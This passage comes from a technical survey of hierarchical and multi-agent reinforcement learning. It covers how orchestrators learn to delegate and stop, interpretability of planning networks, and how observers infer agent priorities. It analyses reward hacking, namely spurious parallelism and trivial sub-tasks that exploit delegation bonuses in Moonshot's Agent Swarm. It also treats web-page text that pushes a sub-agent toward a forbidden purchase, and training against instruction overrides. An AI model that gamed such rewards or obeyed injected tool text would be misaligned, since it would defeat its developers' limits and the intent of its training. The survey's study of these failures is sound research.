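The fifth decision, when to stop, is the least developed. Zhang's collection of 84 works, which runs to 4 May 2026 and doesn't aim to be complete, contains no method that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train this decision. Its orchestrators stop when an outside check accepts the answer or when they reach a fixed number of steps.

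A learned rule would weigh the likely benefit of another round against a penalty for running it, much as an option's termination function does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the current answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and another round of checking would raise that to 84%. The round is worth 0.04, so the orchestrator should continue if the penalty is 0.02 and stop if it is 0.05. The orchestrator has to estimate both percentages, which is difficult.

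*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a small controller that decides during a run whether to stop it early. The researchers train the orchestrator first, then record runs in which every agent completes its work. At each point in a run, they calculate whether stopping there would have saved time and kept the accuracy of the full run. The controller learns to predict this from the question, how far the run has got, and how much the agents' answers agree.

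There is now at least one explicitly trained stopping rule, although it learns from recorded runs rather than by trying out different stopping points. It could also fail when agents agree for a bad reason. For example, if four sub-agents all read the same outdated price list, their agreement would make further checking look unnecessary.

Other recent orchestrators learn when to stop only indirectly. E3-Orch, by Liu, Luo and colleagues, decides after each round whether to continue, but only its sub-goals and plans are scored in training. The trained version of AOrchestra imitates everything a stronger model did, including its decisions to finish. In Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues' *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a separate program checks whether each plan is valid, and the run ends when the program accepts a plan or the run reaches its step limit.

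### How Moonshot trained its Agent Swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes Agent Swarm in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on its K2.5 language model. The company measured the results itself, and Zhang notes that the report omits too much for others to reproduce the training.

Only the orchestrator learns. Its sub-agents are frozen copies of the same model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator treats their reports as information about the outside world, like the results of a web search. Moonshot says it froze the sub-agents because the final answer doesn't show which of them did their jobs well, so it is a poor guide to how each should change, and because training every model at once is unstable. HIRO's manager had the same instability problem when its worker kept improving. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones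 later.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

An example with invented numbers shows why the first bonus is useful. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The orchestrator gets 50% of tasks right when it works alone, but only 30% when it delegates, because it doesn't yet divide tasks well. If only the final result counts, it will learn to work alone and never get enough practice at dividing tasks. The report calls this *serial collapse*. A bonus of 0.3 for creating sub-agents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating.

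The bonus also lets the orchestrator earn 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do and solving the task itself. The report calls this *spurious parallelism*, and a second bonus, r_finish, is meant to prevent it. Suppose r_finish is worth up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of sub-tasks completed. If genuine sub-agents complete 90% of their sub-tasks and useless ones complete none, genuine delegation earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.87, compared with 0.8 for spurious parallelism.

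The orchestrator could also exploit this bonus by handing out trivial sub-tasks that any model can complete, which would earn it 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. Moonshot therefore phases out both bonuses. Fake delegation then earns 0.5, while genuine delegation earns, on average, the share of tasks it gets right. If practice has raised that share to 70%, genuine delegation earns more, at 0.7.

If the bonuses end before the orchestrator delegates well, it may go back to working alone, and if they last too long, it may learn to pursue the bonuses for their own sake. Zhang notes that Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for removing them. Zhang also describes r_parallel as a reward for real gains in speed, whereas the technical report describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents, which is much easier to exploit.

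### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, measured in *critical steps*. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. The count is

critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose looking up each heat pump takes 10 steps. A single agent needs 120 steps for all 12. If the orchestrator spends one step creating four sub-agents with three heat pumps each, the stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If it gives nine heat pumps to one sub-agent and one to each of the others, the stage takes 91. An even division of work therefore scores better on this measure.

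Adding five sub-agents with nothing to do would leave the count at 31, bringing no advantage but also no penalty, even though the extra computation costs money. The same applies when two sub-agents look up the same heat pump at the same time.

The training tasks also encourage the orchestrator to delegate. Many require searching a large number of independent sources, or following several lines of reasoning before combining them. A single agent would struggle to finish these within the limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contain no instruction to delegate, but the designers chose tasks that are easier to complete by delegating.

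### What Moonshot reports

The table shows Moonshot's scores for K2.5 on three benchmarks. BrowseComp involves finding facts that are hard to locate online, WideSearch involves collecting many items of information, and Swarm Bench is the company's own test.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

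On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, though it may have used more computation in total.

The swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp shrinks when the single agent manages its memory better. Long searches fill the model's context window, and a single K2.5 agent that discarded old material when this happened scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from giving each sub-agent a fresh, short context. Moonshot itself describes the swarm as a form of memory management.

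Swarm Bench is weaker evidence because Moonshot designed its tasks to reward parallel work. All three comparisons are also between a swarm and a single agent, so they don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having sub-agents. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together, which suggests that the orchestrator learned something useful about delegation.

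Moonshot announced on its Kimi website that the swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang cites company figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. The survey contains no independent confirmation of either set of figures.

### Did the delegation help?

GRPO credits every token in an answer equally, so when a run of 1,500 steps succeeds, it would reinforce a useless delegation as strongly as a useful one. Over enough runs, the useless delegation appears in failures about as often as in successes, and its credit averages out. Until then, what the orchestrator learns can depend on chance.

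Zhang adds that contributions are often very unequal. One message, such as "this plan won't work because the supplier has closed", may save a run, while hundreds of routine messages change nothing. The survey covers one method, C3, that estimates a message's effect by replacing it with alternatives and comparing the results. The computation this method needs grows quickly in long runs.

The decision to spawn a sub-agent is harder still to judge, because it has to be compared with a run that never took place. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 70% of the time if it delegates the warranty search and would succeed 65% of the time if it did the search itself. Delegation then adds about one success in every twenty runs, but a run that succeeded because of delegation looks the same as one that would have succeeded anyway. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 runs with delegation and 1,400 without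 to detect the difference reliably. Methods that rank sub-goals by causal effect face a similar problem, and solve it by forcing the agent to try both alternatives.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from sub-agents to train the orchestrator's individual decisions, which shortens the wait for a learning signal. The final reward arrives only after several sub-agents have finished, and each may work for dozens of steps before it reports back. The feedback helps only as far as it is accurate, and a sub-agent that misunderstood its task may report success.

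The same paper proposes a system that can change a sub-agent's goal, background, tools and budget while it is running. In most systems, these stay fixed until the sub-agent reports back, so it runs like an option under call and return. The orchestrator can change them only by starting a new sub-agent, which loses the work in progress.

### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

E3-Orch tackles the credit problem by repeating parts of a run. In each round, its orchestrator proposes a *milestone*, an intermediate aim such as "find the price of every heat pump". It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into sub-tasks, assigns each one to a sub-agent and records which sub-tasks depend on others. Sub-tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time, and the orchestrator uses the results to propose the next milestone.

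For training, Liu, Luo and colleagues record several complete runs and randomly pick decisions from them. For each decision, they keep everything before it, have the orchestrator decide again, and let the run continue to the end. Suppose the orchestrator already has the names of the 12 heat pumps. In one branch it sends a single sub-agent to find all the prices, and in another it sends four. Both branches start from the same list of names, so a difference in success can't be due to an earlier search that happened to go well.

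Each decision then gets three rewards. One is for success, one is for costing less than the alternatives from the same starting point, and one is for producing a valid plan that the sub-agents can execute. The reward for success takes into account how many runs followed the decision. If k of n runs succeeded, it is

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. R is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed in all n runs, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. One success in one run gives 0.83, while four in four give more than 0.99. A simple average would give both decisions 1, although the evidence for the second is much stronger.

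R measures how strong the evidence is that a decision is better than a hopeless one, not how good the decision is. Four successes in eight runs give an R of 0.985, which is higher than for one success in one run and nearly as high as for four in four. Fairly good decisions could therefore be hard to tell from excellent ones. In these tests, however, replacing R with the simple average lowered E3-Orch's scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

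Repeating decisions from a shared starting point mattered more. Training on independent runs instead lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points and increased the sub-agents' token use. Removing the reward for low cost increased token use by 24% to 82% and slightly lowered scores.

The method still doesn't fully answer Zhang's question about spawning. Every plan in E3-Orch assigns its sub-tasks to sub-agents, so the branches compare different ways of delegating, and none of them has the orchestrator do the work itself for comparison.

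### What E3-Orch learned

E3-Orch's orchestrator is a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on about 7,000 tasks with frozen sub-agents. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, simulated household tasks and shopping, and research questions. E3-Orch scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest competitor on each benchmark. It kept its lead when the researchers replaced the sub-agents with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, without retraining the orchestrator.

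The orchestrator also learned to choose between a cheap, weak sub-agent and an expensive, strong one. During training, the cheap sub-agent's share of the work rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. Its share fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks, so the orchestrator didn't simply learn to prefer the cheaper or the stronger model.

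The quality of the sub-agents matters more than these gains from orchestration. On GAIA, E3-Orch scored 20.5 with Qwen2.5-7B sub-agents and 45.7 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini without an orchestrator scored 26.5, which is higher than the trained orchestrator with the weaker Qwen sub-agents.

### Learning by imitation

An orchestrator can also learn by copying successful runs. This avoids the long search for a good strategy, but a person or another system must first produce runs to copy.

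AOrchestra's main results involve no training. Its orchestrator cannot act on a task directly, only delegate or finish. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash as both orchestrator and sub-agent, it scored 80.0 on GAIA, compared with 66.1 for OpenHands, the best competing system that used the same model. It also led on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work (52.9 against 34.3), and on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software fixes (82 against 64). With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the sub-agent, however, a simpler system called Mini-SWE scored 84 on SWE-Bench Verified, against AOrchestra's 76.

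To test the effect of training, Ruan and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 57.0 on GAIA. They then trained it to imitate about 2,000 runs by Gemini-3-Flash, and its score rose to 68.5. The average cost per task also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, and the trained model made 56% more attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making more attempts rather than delegating better. The untrained Gemini-3-Flash orchestrator still scored well above the trained model and cost $0.79 per task.

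Ruan and colleagues also improved an orchestrator without changing its parameters. Over five rounds, a language model read records of earlier runs and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions. The score on GAIA rose from 72.1 to 75.2, a gain of about five tasks on the 165-task test set. The average cost fell proportionally more, from $0.70 to $0.57.

The two trained orchestrators share only one benchmark:

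| | E3-Orch | AOrchestra, trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Training | Trial and error on about 7,000 tasks | Imitation of about 2,000 runs |
| Form of delegation | A plan whose parts can run at the same time | One sub-task at a time |
| Sub-agents on GAIA | Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Score on GAIA | 20.5 or 45.7 | 68.5 |

The GAIA scores don't show that imitation works better, since AOrchestra had different sub-agents and tools. A fair comparison would require training the same orchestrator both ways with the same sub-agents.

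Imitation doesn't remove the credit problem either. Mangannavar and colleagues trained a small orchestrator, called HALO, to choose among 21 specialised agents that repair formal descriptions of planning problems. They trained it only on runs that ended in a plan the checking program accepted, and treated each choice in those runs as correct. But a run can succeed despite a pointless repair in the middle, and HALO would learn to copy that repair too. Still, HALO matched or beat an orchestrator based on GPT-5-mini, and cut the cost of orchestration from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. The method depends on a reliable automatic check, which exists for formal plans but not for most everyday work.

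### Whose instructions should a sub-agent follow?

A sub-agent reads text from several sources, which may contain conflicting instructions. Suppose the developer of the heat-pump service has forbidden all purchases. The user asks for exact prices, and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to "get the final price, whatever it takes". The sub-agent then reads on a web page that the final price appears only after a purchase. It should report that it couldn't get the price, because the developer's rule takes priority over the orchestrator's instruction and the web page has no authority to instruct it.

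This is a strict ranking, like the lexicographic ordering of objectives, but it ranks sources of instructions rather than the agent's goals. The usual order puts the developer first, then the user, and then text from tools and web pages. An orchestrator's place in this order is less obvious. It acts for the user and the developer, so it makes sense for its instructions to carry their authority only within the limits those two set.

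In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow such an order using two kinds of examples. When instructions were compatible, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if the lower one weren't there. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attempts to override its instructions much better, including kinds of attempts that weren't in its training, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests.

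Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models respect the ranking when nobody is attacking them. They gave models pairs of conflicting instructions about simple matters such as the language or length of an answer, one in the developer's message and the other in the user's. The models often failed to follow the developer. They also tended to favour certain kinds of instruction regardless of who gave them, so a model may appear to obey the developer only because it was asked for something it tends to do anyway. Resistance to attacks is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a general ranking.

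The rewards used to train orchestrators, Moonshot's three terms and E3-Orch's three rewards, measure results, cost, valid plans and the use of sub-agents. None of them depends directly on whose instructions a sub-agent followed. Moonshot also uses other reward models in K2.5's training to score how strictly the model follows instructions, but a model can follow instructions closely and still choose wrongly between two that conflict. The sub-agents are frozen while the orchestrator learns, so they keep whatever ranking of instructions they had before.

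When an orchestrator delegates a task, it chooses what background the sub-agent receives, and it may leave out the ban on purchases because the ban seems irrelevant to finding a price. The sub-agent may then place the order. Better ranking in the sub-agent can't solve this problem, because the sub-agent never received the ban. In AOrchestra's test, selecting background improved the sub-agents' accuracy on their tasks, but the test didn't measure whether the selected background included important rules.

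Text can also gain authority when a sub-agent reports back to the orchestrator. A sub-agent might summarise the web page as "an order is needed to see the price", and the orchestrator might treat this as trusted advice. To avoid that, the orchestrator has to give a sub-agent's report no more authority than the material it came from.

A designer can make both failures less harmful without relying on what the models have learned. Software outside the orchestrator can copy the developer's rules word for word into every delegation. It can also restrict which tools the sub-agents can use. AOrchestra already limits each sub-agent to the tools named in its delegation. If the software never makes a payment tool available, no sub-agent can use one to place an order, however it ranks its instructions.

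## How can an observer find out what an agent is prioritising?

A designer can withhold a payment tool without knowing how an agent ranks its instructions, but deciding how far to trust the agent with its remaining tools requires finding out what it prioritises. The agent's behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect.

### Inferring weights from choices

In the earlier example of a delivery robot, action A is worth 10 for energy and 1 for deliveries, B is worth 2 and 8, and C is worth 7 and 6. Suppose an observer knows these values, and also knows that the robot adds them up with a weight of w on energy and 1 − w on deliveries. If the robot picks C, then C's total must be at least as high as the other two:

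7w + 6(1 − w) ≥ 10w + 1(1 − w), so w ≤ 0.625

7w + 6(1 − w) ≥ 2w + 8(1 − w), so w ≥ 0.286

The weight on energy could be anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.63, so the observer can't yet tell which sub-goal counts for more.

Further choices narrow the range. Suppose the robot next chooses between an action worth 8 for energy and 3 for deliveries and one worth 4 for energy and 7 for deliveries. The two tie when the energy weight, w, is 0.5, so if the robot takes the second, w is at most 0.5. It then chooses between an action worth 6 for energy and 4 for deliveries and one worth 3 for energy and 6 for deliveries, which tie when w is 0.4. If it takes the first, w is between 0.4 and 0.5. A choice is informative only if its tie falls inside the remaining range. If every tie fell in the middle of that range, five more choices after the first would shrink the original range to a width of about 0.01.

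This assumes that the robot never makes mistakes. A common way to allow for them is to make the chance of picking an option proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose w is either 0.4 or 0.6, and both are equally likely at first. In the choice where the options tie at w = 0.5, the delivery option is worth 0.8 more than the other if w is 0.4 and 0.8 less if w is 0.6. If the robot picks delivery once, the probability that w is 0.4 rises to 69%, and if it does so three times, to 92%. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies this model to people. Its method starts with a rough belief based on demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to compare specific alternatives.

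*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) also infers a weight vector from demonstrations, by adjusting the weights from several starting points until they fit. It assumes that a person's preferences stay constant and that a weighted sum can express them. Agents with learned priorities often break the first assumption. If the robot picks A when its battery is low and B when its battery is full, with the same values both times, no single weight fits both choices. An observer who attributes the mismatch to mistakes by the robot might settle on a weight near 0.5, which would be wrong in both situations. Estimating a separate weight for each battery level avoids this, but it takes many more observations, and the observer has to guess that battery level matters.

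### Why different objectives can explain the same choices

Even with a long record of choices, an observer's conclusions depend on the rule they assume the agent follows. A robot that ranks deliveries first, with a tolerance of 2, also picks C, as does one that ranks energy first, with a tolerance of 3. Their priorities are opposite, but an observer who assumed a weighted sum would infer the same range of weights for both.

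An observer is also uncertain about the agent's objectives. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if a reward is the same for every action, all behaviour is optimal, so that reward fits anything an agent does. Rescaling a reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

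Some of the alternatives look like real preferences. For example, a robot might gain 4.5 points for entering the hall, lose 0.5 for each step it stays there, and lose 5 when it leaves, in addition to its other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving on the next step loses it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, which cancels the gain. Staying longer doesn't change the total, so this robot behaves just like one with no interest in the hall. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that behaviour is generally ambiguous in this way, because an observer can choose a value for each state and then find a reward that fits both those values and the behaviour.

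The paper also shows that observing a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor can remove the ambiguity. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty for leaving the hall is only 2.5 at the moment of entry, so the second robot would gain 2 points by stepping in and out. If it doesn't make this detour, the hall reward doesn't exist. However, an engineer would already need the reward in question to train such a robot.

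More observations of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) notes that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this is often harmless, because every plausible reward may lead to the same outcome in a given application. An observer who only wants to predict a robot's behaviour in the house where it already works may not need to know which reward is correct. The correct reward matters if the robot moves to a house where the plausible rewards favour different actions.

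Observing an agent in several environments therefore helps more than observing it for longer in one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an observer who can vary both the environment and a known extra reward, which serves as a unit of measurement. If a robot gives up a delivery for a bonus of 3 but not for a bonus of 2, the delivery is worth between 2 and 3. Two candidate rewards that lead to the same best behaviour in every such task can differ only by a constant added to every state, which has no practical effect. But a trained network may not respond to a new bonus, and no observer can try every task. Several descriptions of the agent's priorities will therefore usually fit its behaviour, as in the example of a company that pursues both profit and pleasant work.

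### What a displayed weight reveals

An observer who can print an agent's weights, as with Liu and colleagues' explorer, doesn't have to infer them from the agent's choices, but the numbers still need some interpretation.

One difficulty is that the weights depend on the units used. If the delivery robot counts parcels instead of crates, with three parcels to a crate, a choice of C implies a weight on energy between 0.55 and 0.83. A displayed weight of 0.6 when the robot counts parcels is equivalent to 0.33 when it counts crates. An observer could therefore conclude that the robot puts energy first when it would quite readily give up energy for more deliveries.

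Different weight vectors can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a robot has two objectives, reaching the dock and raising its battery level, whose values are always equal. Weights of 0.7 and 0, 0 and 0.7, or 0.35 and 0.35 then lead to the same behaviour, so a zero weight on reaching the dock doesn't mean that the robot ignores the dock. Coefficients that needn't sum to 1, like those in the NetHack agent, can also be redundant. If each of five rewards could have a coefficient of 0, 0.5 or 1, 31 of the 243 combinations would be half-strength copies of others, with the same best behaviour.

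The low level may also respond weakly to its weights, so even a large change in the displayed weights may not change the action. For example, the delivery robot still picks C when its weight on energy rises from 0.3 to 0.6. An observer with access to the low-level controller can check for this by keeping the state fixed, trying different weights and recording the action. If every setting led to the same action, the observer could learn nothing from the weights about the agent's behaviour in that state.

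This check has to cover the states that matter, because the same weight can have different effects in different states. For example, the explorer's weight on energy had a different effect once no batteries were left.

### A maze network with two goals

Most agents don't have a weight vector that an observer can print, so the observer has to look for priorities in the activations of the agent's network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, using a network of 3.5 million parameters trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

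The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a square where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and tried to predict its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the walking and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network's priority therefore depended partly on the layout. Straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers allowed for walking distance, so cheese just behind a wall could attract the network even when the route to it was long.

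The activations halfway through the network form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

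Mini and colleagues could often send the network to a place they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. Raising one activation in each of the 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

These channels show where the cheese is, but not whether the network will go there. The network could represent the cheese and still head for the corner, and it sometimes ignored the artificial target. An observer who finds a sub-goal in a network still has to find out what makes the network pursue it over another.

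### Reading the plans of a Sokoban player

Two groups have gone further with networks that play Sokoban, a game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Earlier work had suggested that these networks plan ahead, partly because they solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether such a network stores its future moves. For each square on an 8-by-8 board, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 games and tested them on data from another 1,000.

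A probe can sometimes compute the answer itself from information about the board, so its success may be little evidence of the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using small probes, with 160 adjustable numbers each, and by training others on the raw board for comparison. The probes that read the network's activations did far better. Adding the activations for surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at the matching place in its own grid.

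The probes' predictions, when drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, which is consistent with the network improving its plan during the wait.

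To test whether these plans direct the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each type. The random patterns were similar in size to the probe's patterns.

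| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random patterns worked much better than others, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the stored plans influence what the agent does. The experiment is weaker evidence that the network can keep a new plan by itself, because the researchers added the "never" patterns again at every step. It also changed only the agent's route, not its goal of putting boxes on targets, so it doesn't show what would make the agent prefer a different goal.

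### How plans compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design and found they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels across three layers, and 59 of them, which the researchers call *path channels*, record where the agent or a box will move. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means whatever is there will move right. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the other channels.

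Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just because there were more path channels.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's next action in 10,000 situations. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find what predicts behaviour rather than what causes it, because probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's own movements support this well. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the gap for boxes is only about 4 points and the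 probes in the earlier study clearly changed behaviour.

Knowing which channels hold the plan let the researchers trace how the network builds it:

- The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
- Small sets of weights then copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, so that routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other, weaker weights add turns, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
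- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
- Where two routes would move the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The last step is arbitration between competing plans inside a network. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network's representations of both routes were about equally active at first, but the slightly stronger one switched the other off within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. Moves further in the future are represented in separate channels that don't take part in this competition, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down from the same square later.

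The agent prefers short routes because routes grow a few squares at a time, and a short one usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. The researchers found no penalty for longer routes in the path channels, even though the training reward deducts 0.1 points per step. They used the way routes grow to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have concluded that it avoids extra steps, which describes its behaviour well but would not predict this case.

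Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They analysed one network closely and found the same main mechanisms in four others. But all five networks play a game whose board matches their internal grid, which is largely why the plan is visible. A language model has no such board, so a plan in one would be much harder to find or recognise.

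### High levels that people can read

A designer can avoid some of this inference by making the high level readable from the start. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 20 with hierarchical policies among those that are understandable by design. Only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability, because researchers developed hierarchical learning mainly to improve performance.

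Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, describe NEXUS, in which short rules choose among skills that neural networks carry out. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to rescue divers, fight enemies and surface for oxygen. The rules are:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
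3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The agent checks the rules at every step, so anyone can see why it surfaced. GPT-4o drafted the rules from the game's manual, and the researchers then adjusted thresholds and reordered some priorities by hand, so no agent learned these priorities.

A second version of NEXUS does learn some of its priorities. Its rules only determine which skills the agent may use, and a neural network chooses among them. The agent may always fight, and it may surface when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. It surfaced in about 70% of the steps where it was allowed to, and the rules don't show why it didn't in the other 30%. Emunds and colleagues describe this version as only partially interpretable. In NEXUS, then, people can read the priorities that people and a language model wrote, but not the ones the network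 learned.

The table compares the versions of NEXUS with PQN, a standard method without a hierarchy. In Kangaroo, the agent has to climb to the top platform to rescue a young kangaroo, but it can also earn points by punching monkeys. The ± figures are standard deviations over six training runs.

| High level | Seaquest score | Divers | Kangaroo score | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PQN) | 1,361 ± 295 | 4.8 | 950 ± 280 | 47% |
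| Neural network | 2,101 ± 615 | 9.2 | 1,889 ± 1,771 | 71% |
| Written rules | 2,229 ± 173 | 12.4 | 1,030 ± 553 | 84% |
| Rules, then a neural network | 2,186 ± 1,000 | 10.8 | 909 ± 519 | 86% |

In Seaquest, readable rules didn't lower the score. In Kangaroo, they roughly halved it compared with a neural high level, though the neural results vary so much that the real difference could be much smaller. But the Kangaroo agents with readable rules got further up the level, which is the point of the game. When the researchers removed all enemies from Seaquest without retraining, the agent with readable rules scored 9,417, while the one with a neural high level scored 0. With no enemy nearby, the readable rules move straight on to rescuing divers.

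To get these results, people had to check and correct the generated rules and rewards, and the agents received exact object positions instead of having to recognise objects on the screen. Two older systems whose rules choose single actions, NUDGE and BlendRL, scored higher in Kangaroo than the rule-based versions of NEXUS, with 1,522 and 1,956, but they needed more handwritten logic.

### Rules learned from demonstrations

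An agent can also learn a high-level policy that an observer can read. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BISON, which learns rules for a robot arm from demonstrations. BISON needs a vocabulary of facts, such as "the robot is holding the cup", and a program that detects them.

BISON works backwards from the goal. Suppose a demonstration shows a robot fetching a cup and putting it on a shelf. Just before the last action, the robot must have been holding the cup at the shelf, so the rule is to put an object down if the robot is holding it at its destination. One action earlier, the robot was holding the cup somewhere else, so the rule is to move to the destination. BISON then replaces "cup" and "shelf" with variables, so the rules apply to any object and place. Each rule also gets a priority number based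 on how many actions remained in the demonstration:

| Priority | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding an object at its destination | Put it down |
| 2 | Holding an object somewhere else | Go to its destination |
| 3 | Hand free, next to an object that needs moving | Pick it up |
| 4 | Hand free, away from an object that needs moving | Go to the object |

The robot follows the applicable rule with the lowest number. Anyone can read these learned priorities, but the numbers measure how close an action is to finishing something, not how much the result matters. If a robot has to move both a fire extinguisher and a cup, the same rules apply to both, and BISON breaks ties arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues prove that a finite set of demonstrations can be enough for the rules to solve problems of any size, but only under certain conditions. A central one is that the robot can achieve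 the parts of its goal independently and in any order.

BISON learned from problems with three objects and was tested on problems with up to ten, in eight simulated environments. It succeeded 79% of the time on average, and between 54% and 99% depending on the environment. Using readable rules didn't reduce performance in these tests. In the standard block-moving task, BISON succeeded 99% of the time, while a neural network that received the same facts but no high-level actions succeeded 33% of the time. Without a robot to carry them out, the rules could solve problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute.

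### A readable top over an opaque bottom

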